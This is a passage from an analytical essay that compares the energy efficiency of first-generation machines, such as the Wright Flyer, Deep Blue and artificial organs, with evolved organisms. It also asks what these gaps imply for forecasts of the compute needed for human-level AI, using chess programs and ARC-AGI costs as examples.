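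Large gaps between machines and organisms can also go unnoticed because biologists don't fully understand what organisms do. Christiano noted that nobody understands many of the liver's functions well enough to copy them, and worried that this would tend to be true of exactly the hardest things organisms do. He thought a small intestine that worked inside the body would be much harder to build than a machine for turning food into electricity.

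People may not think to compare a machine with an organism when the machine is far better. No animal can send a message across an ocean in a second, so a table of organs and their replacements does not include telephone cables. Leaving out such cases makes machines look worse overall and makes the gaps between machines and organisms look more uniform.

### Flight

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals and nine machines. It is more useful here than a table of modern devices because it includes the first aeroplane. The figures below are its mean estimates.

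| Animal or machine | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.47 | 0.0078 |
| P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter | 0.38 | 0.083 |
| Gossamer Albatross, the pedal-powered aircraft that crossed the English Channel | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
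| Vickers Vimy | 0.17 | 0.038 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic | 0.12 | 32 |
| Paramotor, a paraglider with a propeller on the pilot's back | 0.079 | 0.36 |
| Wright Model B | 0.078 | 0.16 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |

The Flyer comes last when the measure includes mass. It scores 0.022 to 0.061, while the albatross scores 1.4 to 3.0, roughly 20 to 140 times as high. The butterfly's mean score is about 5 times the Flyer's. If the measure includes only distance, the 747 comes last and the Flyer falls in the middle of the machines. In *Flights of wonder*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote that evolution mostly won.

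Physics explains why the first column covers less than two orders of magnitude and the second more than eight. An aircraft in level flight needs lift equal to its weight, m × g, where g is the strength of gravity. Its drag is that weight divided by the glide ratio L, which is the number of metres it can glide for each metre it drops. If the aircraft turns a share η of its fuel energy into useful work against drag, then

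mass × distance / energy = η × L / g

Mass cancels out on the right side of the formula, so a butterfly and an airliner can get similar scores. For a 747 with an η of about a third and a glide ratio of about 18, the formula gives 0.61 kg·m/J, the same as AI Impacts' mean. Life Itself's *Planes II*, a chapter on the physics of flight, also discusses birds and a 747 together. But distance per unit of energy is inversely proportional to mass, so heavy machines score poorly on that measure even if they are well designed.

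The formula also shows that the albatross gets a lot of help from the wind. With a glide ratio of about 20, even a bird whose muscles wasted no energy could score only 2.0 in still air, but the albatross's mean score is 2.2. Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, divided the bird's average ground speed, 12 metres per second, by the roughly 50 watts it uses in flight, and did not count energy from moving air. Maywar, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Differential impacts of wind and waves on albatross flight performance*, point out that the motion of the air greatly affects how much energy animals use to fly. If muscles turn about a fifth of their energy into work, an albatross without the wind's help would score about 0.4, a little less than an Airbus A320.

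The butterfly also benefits from soaring. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) assumes that monarchs soar on air currents 50 to 85 per cent of the time. Its very rough figures for slow powered flight alone imply an efficiency of about 0.09 kg·m/J.

However, the Flyer's score is low partly because AI Impacts used its speed over the ground on its 852-foot flight. According to the Wrights' statement of January 1904, reprinted in Smithsonian Education's *First Flight*, the aeroplane was flying directly into a strong wind and travelled a little more than half a mile through the air. Using its speed through the air makes its score about three times as high, or 0.07 to 0.19, and it is probably no longer the lowest machine in the table.

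In still air, the first aeroplane was about as efficient as a butterfly and perhaps 2 to 6 times less efficient than an albatross. This gap is less than one order of magnitude, well below the 2 to 3 orders of magnitude that Christiano considers typical. A small gap makes sense for a machine that has to lift its own engine. Kokotajlo found, in work for the Center on Long-Term Risk, that the Flyer's engine was close to bird muscle in power for its weight.

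In 2022 AI Impacts added a tenth machine, the solar-powered Airbus Zephyr S drone, but overstated its efficiency by counting only one battery charge for a flight of 56,000 kilometres. *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) gives it a score of 111.7 kg·m/J, about fifty times the albatross's. The flight lasted about 1,500 hours, so the batteries must have recharged about 60 times. Counting every charge brings the score below 2, and including the sunlight that powered the motors directly during the day would lower it further.

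AI Impacts treats its results as weak evidence about what engineers or evolution could achieve, because the sample is small and nobody designed any of these machines purely to score well on either measure. The researchers started with the 747 and the two animals, then looked for machines built for fuel economy, and included several other planes for reasons they no longer remembered. They also wanted to include very small drones but could not find data.

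### What a proper test would need

To test whether first versions are close to the minimum viable efficiency, we need to estimate that minimum independently of them. If we set it at whatever the first machine achieved, every first machine would count as barely feasible.

The Wright brothers estimated the minimum power their aeroplane would need before they built it. In *How We Made The First Flight*, Orville Wright recalled that they asked engine makers for at least 8 horsepower and thought anything less would be useless. The engine they built themselves gave 12 horsepower. The extra power let them make the aeroplane sturdier, which raised its planned weight from 550 pounds to 750 or 800.

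Then Octave Chanute, an engineer who advised the Wright brothers, warned that they might lose 20 per cent of the power between engine and propellers. They had allowed for only 5 per cent, and the extra loss would have more than used up their surplus. By their own calculations, therefore, the Flyer had less than about a fifth more power than it needed, an overshoot of under 0.08 orders of magnitude. This is one of the few cases in which the overshoot can be estimated, and it supports the early-building argument. It also suggests that overshoots are small partly because builders can use spare power to make a heavier and safer machine.

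The Wrights' minimum applied to their own design. The minimum for all possible aircraft would be far lower, as the Gossamer Albatross later showed. A fair test would compare their design with what the materials and knowledge of the time allowed.

It would also need dated first versions and a rule for deciding what counts as first. Conclusions about early steam power depend on whether Savery's pump or Newcomen's engine is counted as the first. Artificial hearts would raise the same problem, since the first could mean the earliest to keep a patient alive for a day or a later one that a patient could live with.

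Finally, someone would have to choose the sample before looking at the results. AI Impacts planned a comparison that would have mostly met this requirement. *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists 32 candidate problems, from hovering and pumping blood to adhesiveness and toxicity. For each, the researchers meant to collect the best solutions from engineers and evolution, and to track the engineers' progress over time. They wanted to know how efficient the first machines to match evolution's performance were, and how long engineers then took to match its efficiency. They also planned to ask how quickly performance grew around the point of parity, and whether the first successful designs resembled natural ones.

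AI Impacts did not finish the project. In November 2026 the page describing it still listed no results, and the only comparisons on the AI Impacts wiki were about flight.

Even a completed survey might not narrow the forecasts for AI much. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, as in the corrected version of Christiano's table, 32 cases would be enough to estimate the average to within about half an order of magnitude. But a single new technology could still fall 3 orders of magnitude above or below that average, which is as much uncertainty as Cotra already allowed.

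A survey would be more useful if it could explain why the gaps differ. It could plot the gap for each first version against the builder's budget, expressed as a multiple of the organism's budget. If the early-building argument is right, the gap should grow with the budget rather than stay about the same.

The efficiency gap between machine and organism seems to grow with the power available to the machine. A dialysis machine can draw about 450 times as much power as a pair of kidneys and is between 26 and perhaps 260 times less efficient. An artificial heart, whose patient has to carry the batteries, is less than 7 times less efficient than a natural one, and the Wright Flyer was 2 to 6 times less efficient than an albatross in still air. But these are only three cases, none of them chosen in advance, and the dialysis machine and the artificial heart are modern.

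The graph should also include machines that engineers have tried and failed to build. If a patient can carry enough batteries to give an implant ten times the power of the organ it replaces, and engineers have still failed after decades of trying, the implant probably needs more than ten times the organ's power, as long as power is what stops them. Statisticians routinely use lower limits like this, for example in medical trials where some patients are still alive when the study ends. Including these limits would keep the average from reflecting only the organs that are easiest to replace.

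## Evolution did not select for what engineers measure

Even a complete survey of first machines and organisms would be hard to interpret, because natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, and favours efficiency only when it helps them do so. A gene that makes a kidney use less energy spreads only if its carriers end up with more surviving offspring, and one that makes it use more can spread if the benefit outweighs the extra energy used. An organ's efficiency on any one measure is therefore a by-product, and comparing it with a machine's may reveal little about how good either of them is. The same problem applies to machines to a lesser degree, because engineers design most of them to be cheap or reliable rather than to use as little energy as possible.

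Brown (2024), in *Life, Death and Energy*, puts the biological side into a formula for the energy that parents pass on to surviving offspring, per gram of parent:

E = P × G × F × Q

P is the rate at which a generation produces living tissue per gram of its own mass, G is the generation time, F is the share of that tissue that ends up in surviving offspring, and Q is the energy in a gram of tissue. In a stable population parents only replace themselves, so E is about 22.4 kilojoules per gram for every species. An animal that produces tissue ten times as fast as another but has a tenth of the generation time does equally well. Efficiency is not one of the four terms, and although it can help by raising one of them, Brown sees no inherent advantage in it.

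The objection matters for forecasts only if the mismatch is large compared with the gap of 2 to 3 orders of magnitude Christiano found between machines and organs. Biologists have proposed several reasons for a mismatch, and for most of them we can at least roughly estimate its size.

### Power and efficiency

Doing a job efficiently often means doing it slowly. A machine that uses falling water to lift a weight can turn all the available energy into work only if it has unlimited time (Physics Today, 1984).

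In 1922 the chemist and mathematician Alfred Lotka argued that organisms that capture more energy than their competitors will leave more descendants. Selection should therefore increase the flow of energy through living things, as far as their constraints allow. The ecologist Howard Odum had wondered why photosynthesis was so inefficient. In 1955 he and the physicist Richard Pinkerton added that useful power peaks at an intermediate efficiency. *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* (Hall and McWhirter, 2023) traces how these ideas became the "maximum power principle".

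A battery shows where the intermediate efficiency comes from. Let its voltage be V and its internal resistance r, and connect it to a motor or other load with resistance R. The current is V/(r + R), so the load receives a power of V²R/(r + R)². The rest of the energy heats the battery, so the efficiency η is R/(r + R). Putting the two together gives

useful power = (V²/r) × η × (1 − η)

This is zero when η is 0 or 1 and greatest when η is one half, which happens when the load's resistance equals the battery's.

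| Efficiency | Useful power as a share of the maximum |
| --- | --- |
| 50 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 4 per cent |

Power does not always peak at an efficiency of 50 per cent. Odum and Pinkerton's own example was a pulley on which a falling weight lifts a lighter one, and Glazier (2024), in *Power and Efficiency in Living Systems*, notes that its power seems to peak at 61.8 per cent. A short calculation gives the same figure. If the heavy weight is 1 and the light one x, the efficiency is x, the acceleration is proportional to (1 − x)/(1 + x), and the average useful power is proportional to x√((1 − x)/(1 + x)). This peaks where x² + x = 1, so x is 0.618.

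In both cases, an organism built for maximum power would lose less than 0.31 orders of magnitude of efficiency (about a factor of two) compared with a perfect machine. A chain of conversions could lose more, since three steps at 50 per cent efficiency waste seven-eighths of the energy, but Odum cautioned that the principle would operate on only one process at a time. Selection for power alone cannot explain much of a hundredfold gap.

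It is also unclear how often selection favours power. Bettencourt, in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, considers Lotka's idea true because it follows from the laws of physics, but Brown finds no inherent advantage in higher metabolic power. Both views are compatible with Lotka's condition about constraints, since a constraint can be used to explain almost any departure from the maximum. Hall and McWhirter acknowledge that Odum never really tested the principle and sometimes said that a direct test might be impossible. They cite a later study of a Puerto Rican forest where net photosynthesis peaked at an intermediate elevation, as the researchers had predicted. However, trees lower down lose more energy because it is warmer, and those higher up get less light because it is cloudier, so the peak might have appeared there whatever selection favoured.

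In many animals, speed and efficiency rise together. Suppose an animal needs 10 units of food a day to stay alive. If it eats 12 units, it can put 2 of them, or 17 per cent, into growth, but if it eats 20, it can put 10, or half, into growth. Glazier compares this to a car, which wastes less of its fuel on idling once it gets moving, and concludes that trade-offs between power and efficiency are not a general rule in biology.

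### Fast and wasteful cells

Some cells waste most of the energy in their food even when they could use a more efficient method. Cells carry energy in a molecule called ATP. Baker's yeast can make about 18 molecules of ATP from each molecule of glucose by respiration, which uses oxygen, and some other organisms can make up to 38. Fermentation makes only 2 and leaves the rest of the energy in alcohol. *An evolutionary perspective on the Crabtree effect* (Pfeiffer and Morley, 2014) describes how baker's yeast ferments sugar even when it has plenty of oxygen. Fermentation starts at about 150 milligrams of glucose per litre. In one set of experiments, the yield then fell from about half a gram of yeast per gram of sugar to less than a fifth of a gram.

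A likely reason is that a cell can respire only so much sugar at a time. If it has more, it can ferment the surplus or leave it for other cells. *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways* (Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer, 2001) uses models to show that cells that make ATP quickly but wastefully can outcompete slower, more efficient cells when they share the same food.

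Suppose 1,000 cells share a million molecules of glucose. A frugal cell respires one molecule a second, making 18 ATP. A wasteful cell also ferments nine more molecules a second, making 36 ATP in total.

| Population | How long the sugar lasts | ATP per frugal cell | ATP per wasteful cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All frugal | 1,000 seconds | 18,000 | – |
| One wasteful cell | 991 seconds | 17,800 | 35,700 |
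| All wasteful | 100 seconds | – | 3,600 |

The wasteful cell always gets twice as much ATP as its neighbours, so its descendants take over, and the population ends up making a fifth as much ATP from the same sugar. Efficient cells can do better where they live in separate groups, because each group then keeps the sugar it saves.

A rival explanation is that yeast makes alcohol to poison its competitors. Pfeiffer and Morley doubt that this alone explains fermentation, because yeast starts fermenting at sugar levels too low to make a toxic amount of alcohol. As far as they know, it has also kept fermenting in laboratories and factories where it has no competitors. They acknowledge that direct evidence for their own explanation is hard to get. *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* cites experiments in which yeast that evolved to grow faster also produced less cell mass from its food,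 but *An integrative approach to understanding microbial diversity* notes that the trade-off does not appear in every case.

Nilsson and Nielsen (2016), in *Metabolic Trade-offs in Yeast are Caused by F1F0-ATP synthase*, calculated that fermentation makes more ATP than respiration does for a given mass of protein, which a cell has limited room for. *The Warburg Effect is the result of faster ATP production by glycolysis* reports the same for the corresponding pathways in gut bacteria, yeast and mammalian cells. An engineer who measured ATP per gram of sugar would rate a fermenting cell nine times worse than a respiring one, even though the fermenting cell was making better use of its limited protein.

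That is a nearly tenfold mismatch, but it probably matters more for microbes than for organs. A kidney's cells have nearly identical genes and depend on the same body, so a kidney cell that takes more than its share does not help its genes reach the next generation.

### Spare capacity, growth and repair

Organs can do more than they usually have to. Engineers call the ratio of a structure's strength to its expected load its safety factor. According to Hicks and Wang, the zoologist Robert McNeill Alexander applied the idea to animals' bodies in the early 1980s, and the physiologist Jared Diamond then extended it to capacities such as digestion. Diamond's estimates include about 10 for the human pancreas, 4 for the kidneys, 2 for the small intestine, and 1.5 for the thread a spider hangs from. The pancreas's figure is so high because people can digest fat normally until they have lost about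 90 per cent of its enzyme output.

The best safety factor depends on how much the load varies. Suppose one unit of capacity is just enough for the normal load, and each unit reduces an animal's number of offspring by 1 per cent but cuts the risk of a fatal overload tenfold. The animal then does best with about 2.4 units. If the load is less predictable and it takes two units to cut the risk tenfold, the best capacity is about 4.1 units. *Selection for increased safety factors of biological structures as environmental unpredictability increases* (Lowell, 1985) examined this prediction in the shells of limpets, which must resist being prised off rocks.

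A comparison of mass per unit of normal output would understate what pancreatic tissue can do by a factor of ten. But engineers add spare capacity too. Diamond gives a safety factor of about 2 for a steel bridge and about 12 for the cable of a fast passenger lift. Only the difference between the machine's safety factor and the organ's distorts the comparison, usually by less than an order of magnitude.

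Organisms also have to do things that we ask of almost no machine. Nuber and Stein (2025), in *Biological Engineering*, list self-organization, regeneration and replication among them. An animal has to grow from a single cell, keep working while it grows, and repair itself with materials from its food. These requirements rule out many good materials. For example, cells work at body temperature, so they could not forge a steel turbine blade. Nobody knows how efficient an animal could be without these restrictions, so the size of this mismatch is unknown, and it could be the largest of all.

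Still, selection does favour something close to growing quickly with few resources. That may be why organisms in Christiano's table are furthest ahead, often by about four orders of magnitude, on the energy needed to make them, while the solar panel captures a larger share of sunlight than the leaf. The table is too short to settle the matter, but it fits the view that the gap between organisms and machines depends on how strongly selection favoured the trait being measured.

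### Trade-offs between traits

A design is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. Together, these designs form the Pareto front. A bird on the front might fly further on the same food, but only by giving up something else, such as a quick takeoff.

In 2012 Oren Shoval, Uri Alon and colleagues showed that such trade-offs should leave a simple geometric pattern. Suppose an animal has two tasks, each with an ideal body shape, and does each task worse the further its shape is from that ideal. If each possible shape is plotted as a point, then for any shape off the line between the two ideals, some shape on the line is closer to both and therefore better for both tasks. Selection should push animals onto the line, and their position on it depends on how much each task matters where they live. With three tasks the line becomes a triangle.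 Shoval and colleagues found such patterns in bat wings and the beaks of Darwin's finches, among other examples.

How much an organism loses on one trait by serving many depends on the shape of the front. If the scores on n equally important traits must add up to 1, a balanced design scores 1/n on each, so with ten traits it does ten times worse on each than a specialist in that trait. If the squares of the scores must add up to 1, the front bulges outwards and the balanced design scores 1/√n, which for ten traits is only about three times worse than the specialist. So a machine that has to do only one thing might start with an advantage of about threefold or more, before accounting for its designers' skill.

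### Genetic drift

Chance limits how finely selection can tune an organism, because which genes survive depends partly on luck. The smaller the population, the more luck matters. For a new mutation that raises its carriers' number of offspring by a fraction s in a breeding population of N, the chance that everyone will eventually carry it is

(1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−4Ns))

With N at 10,000, a common rough estimate for our ancestors, a mutation with no effect has a 0.0050 per cent chance of taking over. One that increases offspring by a thousandth of a per cent has a 0.0061 per cent chance, and one that reduces them by the same amount has a 0.0041 per cent chance. Selection barely favours the helpful mutation over the harmful one. As a rule of thumb, drift dominates when s is smaller than about 1/(2N), which here is 0.005 per cent.

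Selection can still act on small inefficiencies in an organ that uses a lot of energy. The brain uses about a fifth of a resting person's energy. If the number of offspring rises in proportion to the energy saved, selection can act on any mutation that changes the brain's energy use by more than about 0.025 per cent. Doubling the brain's energy use would take about 2,800 wasteful mutations of that size, so drift alone is unlikely to have made the brain many times less efficient than it could be. Drift should matter even less in bacteria, because their populations are enormous, and more for organs that use little energy.

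Evolution can also fail to reach a better design if every small step towards it makes things worse. In the human eye, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which causes a blind spot. An octopus has no blind spot because its fibres run behind the cells. An engineer could turn the human retina round, but evolution would have to do it through a series of eyes that all worked.

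### Why brains would be efficient anyway

Energy is often scarce, and then efficiency helps an organism survive and reproduce. Lotka suggested that selection favours economical organisms when energy is limited, and Odum and Pinkerton said much the same about raw materials. An animal that does the same things on less food has more left for its young and is less likely to starve in a bad year.

Daniel Kokotajlo applied this to the brain in the post about flight he wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He imagines that human-level AI needs only a simple neural network ten times the size of his brain, trained for ten times as long, and he thinks his brain would look the same even if that were true. A brain ten times the size would need ten times as much energy, make it harder to move about, and hardly fit through the birth canal. A childhood ten times as long would make an animal far more likely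 to die before it had any young. Meanwhile, variations were already arising in millions of individuals, so evolution could find clever improvements with few extra resources. Selection would have favoured a compact, complicated brain with many inborn instincts even if a large, simple one worked just as well.

He adds that much of the brain's complex inborn structure might be there to give an animal the right goals rather than to make it more capable. A highly capable animal with no instincts would not necessarily use its abilities to reproduce.

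On this view, the brain may be very efficient, but that is little evidence of how hard it is to build a machine that does the same work. Aeroplanes work well even though a bird as wasteful as one would soon starve. Kokotajlo says that anyone who argues from an impressive property of the brain that AI is far off has to show that AI needs the property, and that engineers won't find a way to reproduce it soon after they can build and train networks as large as the brain. He thought that how efficiently people learn from data was one of the better candidates, but was not convinced by that either.

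### How close biology comes to its limits

Jacob Cannell makes a stronger claim for the brain's efficiency in *Brain Efficiency*. According to Gietelink Oldenziel's summary in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Cannell claims that the brain is on the Pareto front of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth, and that this front is a physical limit.

Cannell starts from the Landauer limit, the least energy a computer must turn into heat to erase one bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3e-21 joules, though reliable operation needs considerably more. He treats a synaptic signal as roughly equivalent to a multiplication with 8 bits of precision. To get that precision from noisy physical quantities, a synapse has to move about 100,000 charged particles at about 1.6e-20 joules each, or 1.6e-15 joules in total. At 1e14 operations a second, that comes to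 0.16 watts. He estimates that sending signals along the brain's wiring takes at least another 0.1 to 1 watt. He puts the brain's total consumption at about 10 watts and concludes that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for an object of its size.

A smaller brain would have shorter wires and use less energy, but it would be harder to cool. Cannell also thinks the brain is slow because running faster would take too much power. Its neurons fire about a million times more slowly than a chip's clock ticks, and a brain-like machine running at the chip's speed would need about 10 megawatts.

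If Cannell is right that the brain is already near the physical limit of efficiency, engineers would use up most of the possible hardware improvement by the time they matched it. That would leave less room for hardware to improve after the first human-level AI than the early-building argument might suggest. If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than physics allows, hardware could keep improving for decades after matching it. This reasoning applies only to hardware, because Cannell does not estimate how good the brain's software is.

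Critics objected that a brain can be efficient within limits that don't apply to a computer. A data centre does not have to run on food or fit through a birth canal, and it can use powerful pumps for cooling. Cannell largely accepts this. He says machines beat organisms mainly because engineers can use rare materials and very high energy densities, whereas cells have to copy themselves from common materials.

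He and his critics disagreed more sharply about whether evolution reliably finds Pareto-optimal designs. One critic gave photosynthesis as a counterexample, saying plants are at least ten times worse than the best human method at turning sunlight into chemical energy. The best solar cells turn about 39 per cent of direct sunlight into electricity. How a plant compares depends on the stage at which we measure its output.

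| Plant's output | Highest efficiency | Lead of the best solar cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy-carrying molecules inside the leaf, including ATP | 28 per cent | 1.4 times |
| Sugar | 9 per cent | 4 times |
| Harvested crop | 3–6 per cent | 7–13 times |

So the critic's figure is about right for crops, but by the first measure a leaf is better than an ordinary solar panel. None of the rows is a fair comparison, because the solar cell's electricity would still have to be turned into fuel, which would waste some of it, while the plant has already used some of its energy to build and maintain itself.

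Leaves in full sun also discard up to 80 per cent of the light energy they absorb, because the later chemical steps cannot keep up and the excess would damage the leaf. A plant in those conditions would gain little from capturing more light. So, as the objection would lead us to expect, its low efficiency by the engineer's measure is not a sign of bad design.

Stephen Wolfram is much more sceptical about biological design than Cannell. On Wolfram Science, he argues that the trillion or so generations since life began are far too few for evolution to find the best solution to any complicated problem. He suspects that most features of organisms were merely easy for it to find and good enough not to be fatal.

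Both could be right about the same organism, because a design can easily be Pareto-optimal when many traits count. Suppose 1,000 designs have random, independent scores on two traits. On average, only seven or eight will be Pareto-optimal. With ten traits, about 765 will be, without any optimization. To show that evolution is a good designer, we would need to compare an organism with the best possible design on the particular measure that interests us.

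### When the mismatch cancels out

The mismatch may not bias a forecast, even if it is large. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that evolution wasn't optimizing only for the chosen measure in the other comparisons either, so the average gap already includes the mismatch. Write the gap for one technology, in orders of magnitude, as

gap = s + m

where s is how far engineers lag behind evolution in general, and m is how much more or less strongly selection pressed for that particular measure. Averaging over many technologies gives s plus the average m. A forecaster does not need to separate the two if the brain's m is about average. If it isn't, the forecast will be wrong by the difference.

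The brain's m may well be unusual. Because the brain uses so much energy, selection has probably favored energy efficiency more strongly there than in most organs, so machines should be further behind it than average. But Cotra's forecast is in FLOP, and there was no selection pressure to limit the number of operations as long as each used little energy. A brain might use many low-energy operations for a task that a computer could do with fewer operations that each use more energy. In that case, applying the average gap would overestimate the FLOP a machine needs.

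Kokotajlo raised a similar problem about training. The commenter had assumed that evolution would also select for the best performance from a given amount of computation. Kokotajlo replied that evolution faced separate pressures to limit brain size and the length of childhood, but no pressure to minimize their product, the computation used in training. For all anyone knew, a brain a thousand times smaller with ten times as much training might be better, and it would use a hundredth of the computation. In that case, Cotra's lifetime anchor, which starts from the 1e24 FLOP of a human upbringing, would start 100 times too high.

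The objection does not affect the claim that first versions cluster near the lowest efficiency that works, because that minimum does not depend on how efficient the organism is. In the earlier example, a builder can match a 20-watt organ with a 20-kilowatt machine. If the organ had evolved to need 200 watts for the same output, the builder would make the same machine at the same date, and only the ratio of their power use would change, from 1,000 to 100. Many first versions, such as Newcomen's engine, also have no obvious counterpart in nature.

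The same arithmetic applies to the formula M = B × 10^g, where B is the brain's computing power and M is the machine's. If the brain does ten times more computation than its abilities require, B is ten times too high, but the correct g for the brain is lower by one, so M stays the same. This cancellation happens only if g is measured from the brain itself. Forecasters have to estimate g from eyes, kidneys and solar panels instead, so any waste specific to the brain raises their forecast of M by the same factor.

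### First machines and old lineages

Comparing the Wright Flyer with an albatross is unfair if we want to know whether engineers are better designers than evolution. The Flyer was the first of its kind, while the albatross's ancestors had been flying for more than 100 million years. A fair comparison would be with one of the first animals to fly, but nobody has measured how much energy those used.

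The first flying animals may have been barely able to fly. Like technology, evolution works in small steps, and an animal will use flight as soon as it can barely fly, if that helps it. Feathers seem to have kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew, much as engines powered trains and boats before they powered aircraft. *Application of Finite-Time and Control Thermodynamics to Biological Processes at Multiple Scales* (Roach, Salamon and colleagues, 2018) argues that living systems generally put power before efficiency early in their development and become more efficient over longer periods. Many machines have a similar history, although how a living system develops is only a loose guide to how a lineage evolves.

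The unfairness of comparing first machines with mature organs doesn't matter to a forecaster, because the machine has to match the human brain as it is now. Such comparisons can still guide forecasts if the brain is mature too.

Evolution may not have had time to refine some human abilities. Neurons are more than 500 million years old, but the abilities that set people apart from other apes have had only about 6 million years to evolve, and our ancestors were never selected for their ability to write software. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that humans are probably the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilization, since the first species able to do it would have done so. This is the early-building argument applied to evolution. If it is right, human reasoning is itself a first version, and AI may have less of a gap to close in reasoning than in vision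 or movement. Cannell disagrees because he thinks the human brain is essentially an enlarged primate brain with language added, so evolution had already refined most of what people reason with for tens of millions of years.

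## What AI systems show so far

The first machine to beat a world chess champion in a match was far less efficient than he was, even though human reasoning may itself be a first version. Chess is a good test because natural selection never favoured anyone for playing it well. IBM's Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, by its chip designer, Hsu (1999), puts the total at nearly 40 billion for each move. The American Physical Society estimates that Kasparov could examine about three positions a second, or 540 in a three-minute move. Deep Blue therefore searched roughly 70 million times as many positions as Kasparov, and it won the six-game match by one point.

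Deep Blue did much better on other measures. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to process one position, which puts Deep Blue at about 8e12 operations a second. That is roughly a hundredth of Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, though Kasparov's brain was doing much more than playing chess. The 480 chess chips used about a watt each. If the 30 workstations that controlled them brought the total to 10 kilowatts, the machine drew 500 times as much power as a brain. Compared with Kasparov, Deep Blue thus examined almost eight orders of magnitude more positions, used two to three orders of magnitude more power, and performed perhaps two orders of magnitude fewer operations.

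Deep Blue's history fits the early-building argument fairly well. One of Hsu's original goals was to see what would happen if he made a good chess machine of the early 1980s a thousand times faster. In 1996, Kasparov was level with a version of Deep Blue after four games, then worked out its weaknesses and won the last two. The team responded mainly by putting more chess knowledge into the chips. Hsu thought the chips were fast enough and spent little time on making them faster. He thought that more software work could have made the system two to four times faster, and that IBM could have made it more than a hundred times faster by buying more processors. IBM therefore spent much less than it could have, but with the money it did spend, Deep Blue was only just good enough.

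It may not even have been the stronger player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that winning one match does not imply a higher rating. On a Swedish list of chess programs, the top machine did not pass the highest human rating until 2006.

### Human-level chess on a home computer

Programmers later found ways to play chess as well as Deep Blue with far less computation. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tested Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016, against slowed-down copies of itself, and estimated that it would reach Kasparov's level on a home computer sold in 1994. A retest by the same person, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), moved the date to 1997. The home-computer programs of the time did not play that well until about 2006, when they ran on much faster machines.

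The retest measured how Stockfish's rating depends on the number of positions it searches:

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Points lost by halving the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17.5 million | 3302 | 14 |
| 2.2 million | 3240 | 35 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 175 |
| 8,500 | 2238 | 335 |

Stockfish reaches Kasparov's rating of about 2850 by searching about 80,000 positions a move. This is 500,000 times fewer than Deep Blue searched, though still about 150 times more than Kasparov did. A 500,000-fold reduction over 19 years means the number of positions a program needed halved about once a year.

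These figures are rough. A position takes different amounts of work on the two machines, and ratings from games between programs may not carry over to games against people. The match between computers and years is also uncertain. A 1995 Pentium ran Stockfish at 6,200 positions a second, so it would have needed only about 13 seconds to search 80,000. This suggests that a machine from before 1997 might have been fast enough. The experimenter warned that the estimates for years before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few.

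The table also shows how quickly the returns to searching more positions can diminish. A copy of Stockfish that searches twice as many positions as another copy should score about 73 per cent against it near Kasparov's level, but only about 52 per cent at the top of the table. If other programs behave similarly, extra hardware helps a great deal up to human level and much less beyond it.

A programmer in 1997 could hardly have written Stockfish 8, even though it would have run on the computers of the time. Its developers test each change by playing thousands of fast games, which would have taken far longer on the machines of 1997. Some of the program's efficiency therefore came from the computation its developers used to design it.

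### The price of a puzzle

The AI researcher François Chollet devised ARC-AGI, a series of tests. In the first, ARC-AGI-1, the solver looks at a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The scores of OpenAI's language models rose only from 0 to 5 per cent between 2020 and 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 per cent in December 2024.

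For that score, o3 attempted each puzzle 1,024 times and wrote about 57 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per puzzle. OpenAI never sold this version, so ARC Prize used the price of a later model, o3-pro, to estimate the cost at $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. With six attempts, o3 cost about $26 per puzzle and scored 75.7 per cent. Using 172 times as much computation therefore cut the failure rate from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent, or by about a quarter for each tenfold increase.

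Nineteen months later, a small model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek did slightly better for two cents, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

| System | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7 per cent | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5 per cent | $4,560 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 89.0 per cent | $0.02 |

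The cost of a score in the high eighties therefore fell by a factor of about 228,000, from about 900 times a person's fee to 1/250 of that fee. More than two of those five orders of magnitude come from the original run's waste. The DeepSeek model is about 1,300 times cheaper than the six-attempt version, and it also gets many more puzzles right.

Factors other than efficiency may have contributed to the 228,000-fold fall in price, but they seem unlikely to explain most of it. One is competition. OpenAI could set its own price for o3-pro, whereas anyone can download and run DeepSeek's model, which probably keeps that model's price down. Developers have also had longer to train their models on puzzles of this kind. OpenAI had already trained o3 on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize did not know how much that had helped.

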